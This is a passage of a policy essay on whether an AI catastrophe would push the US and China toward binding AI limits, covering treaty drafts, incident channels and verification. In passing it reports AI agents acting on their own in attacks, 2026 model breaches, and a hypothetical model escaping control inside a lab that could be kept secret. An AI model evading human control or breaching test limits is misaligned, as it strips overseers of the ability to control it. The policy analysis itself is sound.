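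Governments would also be giving up something valuable. Companies did not make money from atmospheric nuclear tests, but they sell large AI models, which may also bring military advantages. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any formal condition for lifting the limits, whether or not the danger has passed.

Responsibility for an AI incident may be unclear too. During the missile crisis, both leaders knew whose missiles were in Cuba. After an attack by AI agents, investigators might need weeks to establish whether a person gave the order, the agents acted on their own, or somebody had stolen the model. If the two governments blamed each other in the meantime, they would struggle to begin talks.

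Technical change would also weaken a treaty text prepared in advance. The Western test-ban draft remained usable for almost a year because atmospheric nuclear explosions changed little between August 1962 and July 1963. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate, a computation limit adopted ten months after it was drafted would permit models that would have needed 2.5 times as much computation at the time of drafting. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the head of the technical body to change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so their officials would have to agree again each time the technology advanced.

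### The case for a warning event

The hope that a disaster would overcome these obstacles is plausible. Until one happens, the drawbacks of limits are obvious and the danger is uncertain. Afterwards, leaders can no longer dismiss the danger as speculation, and the public may demand action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects AI mistakes to keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He was discussing military AI, but the same argument could apply to civilian systems.

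Finke adds that binding rules become more likely when governments believe more strongly in a large danger, because they should then worry less about protecting their sovereignty. As evidence, Finke notes that countries accepted international inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, the treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Even the missile crisis did not persuade Khrushchev to accept as many inspections as Kennedy wanted.

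A warning could also stay hidden. The attack of July 2026 became public because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it. If a model escaped control inside its developer's own network or a military laboratory, there might be no outside victim to notice, and the organisation could keep the escape secret. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers legal protection and asylum, but only once governments have adopted it. Until then, the public might depend on employees willing to disclose an incident without those protections.

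Even a public warning is easy to explain away. Anthropic attributed its models' breaches in 2026 to badly configured tests, and a company can correct a configuration without accepting limits on its next model. American officials likewise treated the false missile warnings of 1980 as faults in their own equipment. Liao told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, officials may treat each incident as an isolated failure.

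More troublingly, a warning might speed up the race. An AI system that causes great damage is also visibly powerful, and a government may conclude that it needs a better one before its rival gets it. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI projects exist yet, but they worry that this could change as governments recognise what superintelligence would mean for national power. If a crisis led governments to recognise this before they came to share a fear of the technology, agreement would become harder.

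The warning might also come too late for the limits negotiators had prepared. Once a dangerous model exists, stopping new training is no longer enough, because people can continue to run the existing one. Governments would have to monitor how everyone uses the model, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive than monitoring training. If the developer had released the model openly, governments could not recall the copies.

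The incidents of 2026 support the sceptics so far, since they led to company pauses and an incident channel but no binding limits. They are weak evidence about a catastrophe, though, because they did much less damage. A disaster would be most likely to produce an agreement if it were public, harmed both countries and clearly resulted from an AI system escaping human control. Even then, the first agreement would probably be a temporary halt to the largest training runs, because governments could describe a halt in a page and would not yet have finished the inspection rules.

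### Preparing before a crisis

Proposals for preparing now differ mainly over whether US–China talks should aim at limits at all. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practices on matters such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. The talks would exclude export controls and access to American models, and would include technical experts as well as senior officials. Such an exchange could still help later negotiators if it produced common definitions, such as what a serious incident is or how to count the operations in a training run.

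Scher and colleagues describe a longer path, which they present as a scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The two leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.
2. Their governments open secure channels, give each other advance notice of large training runs, and confidentially disclose the locations and capacities of data centres every year.
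3. They negotiate limits while testing ways to verify them.
4. They put the full agreement into effect.

The incident channel belongs to the second stage. In November 2026 Bessent still described it as something the two governments were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The September announcement did not include advance notice of training runs. To give such notice, both governments would have to get the information from their companies.

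Governments could do some of the work without the other country's consent. Scher and colleagues recommend that they begin tracking chips, pay for trials that use satellite images and public records to find data centres, and develop devices that are harder to tamper with. The devices are the most urgent because they could take up to five years to develop, and a crisis would do little to shorten the testing they need. American and Chinese experts could also test inspection methods at one data centre in each country, which would help them write the draft's missing rules for checking how chips are used.
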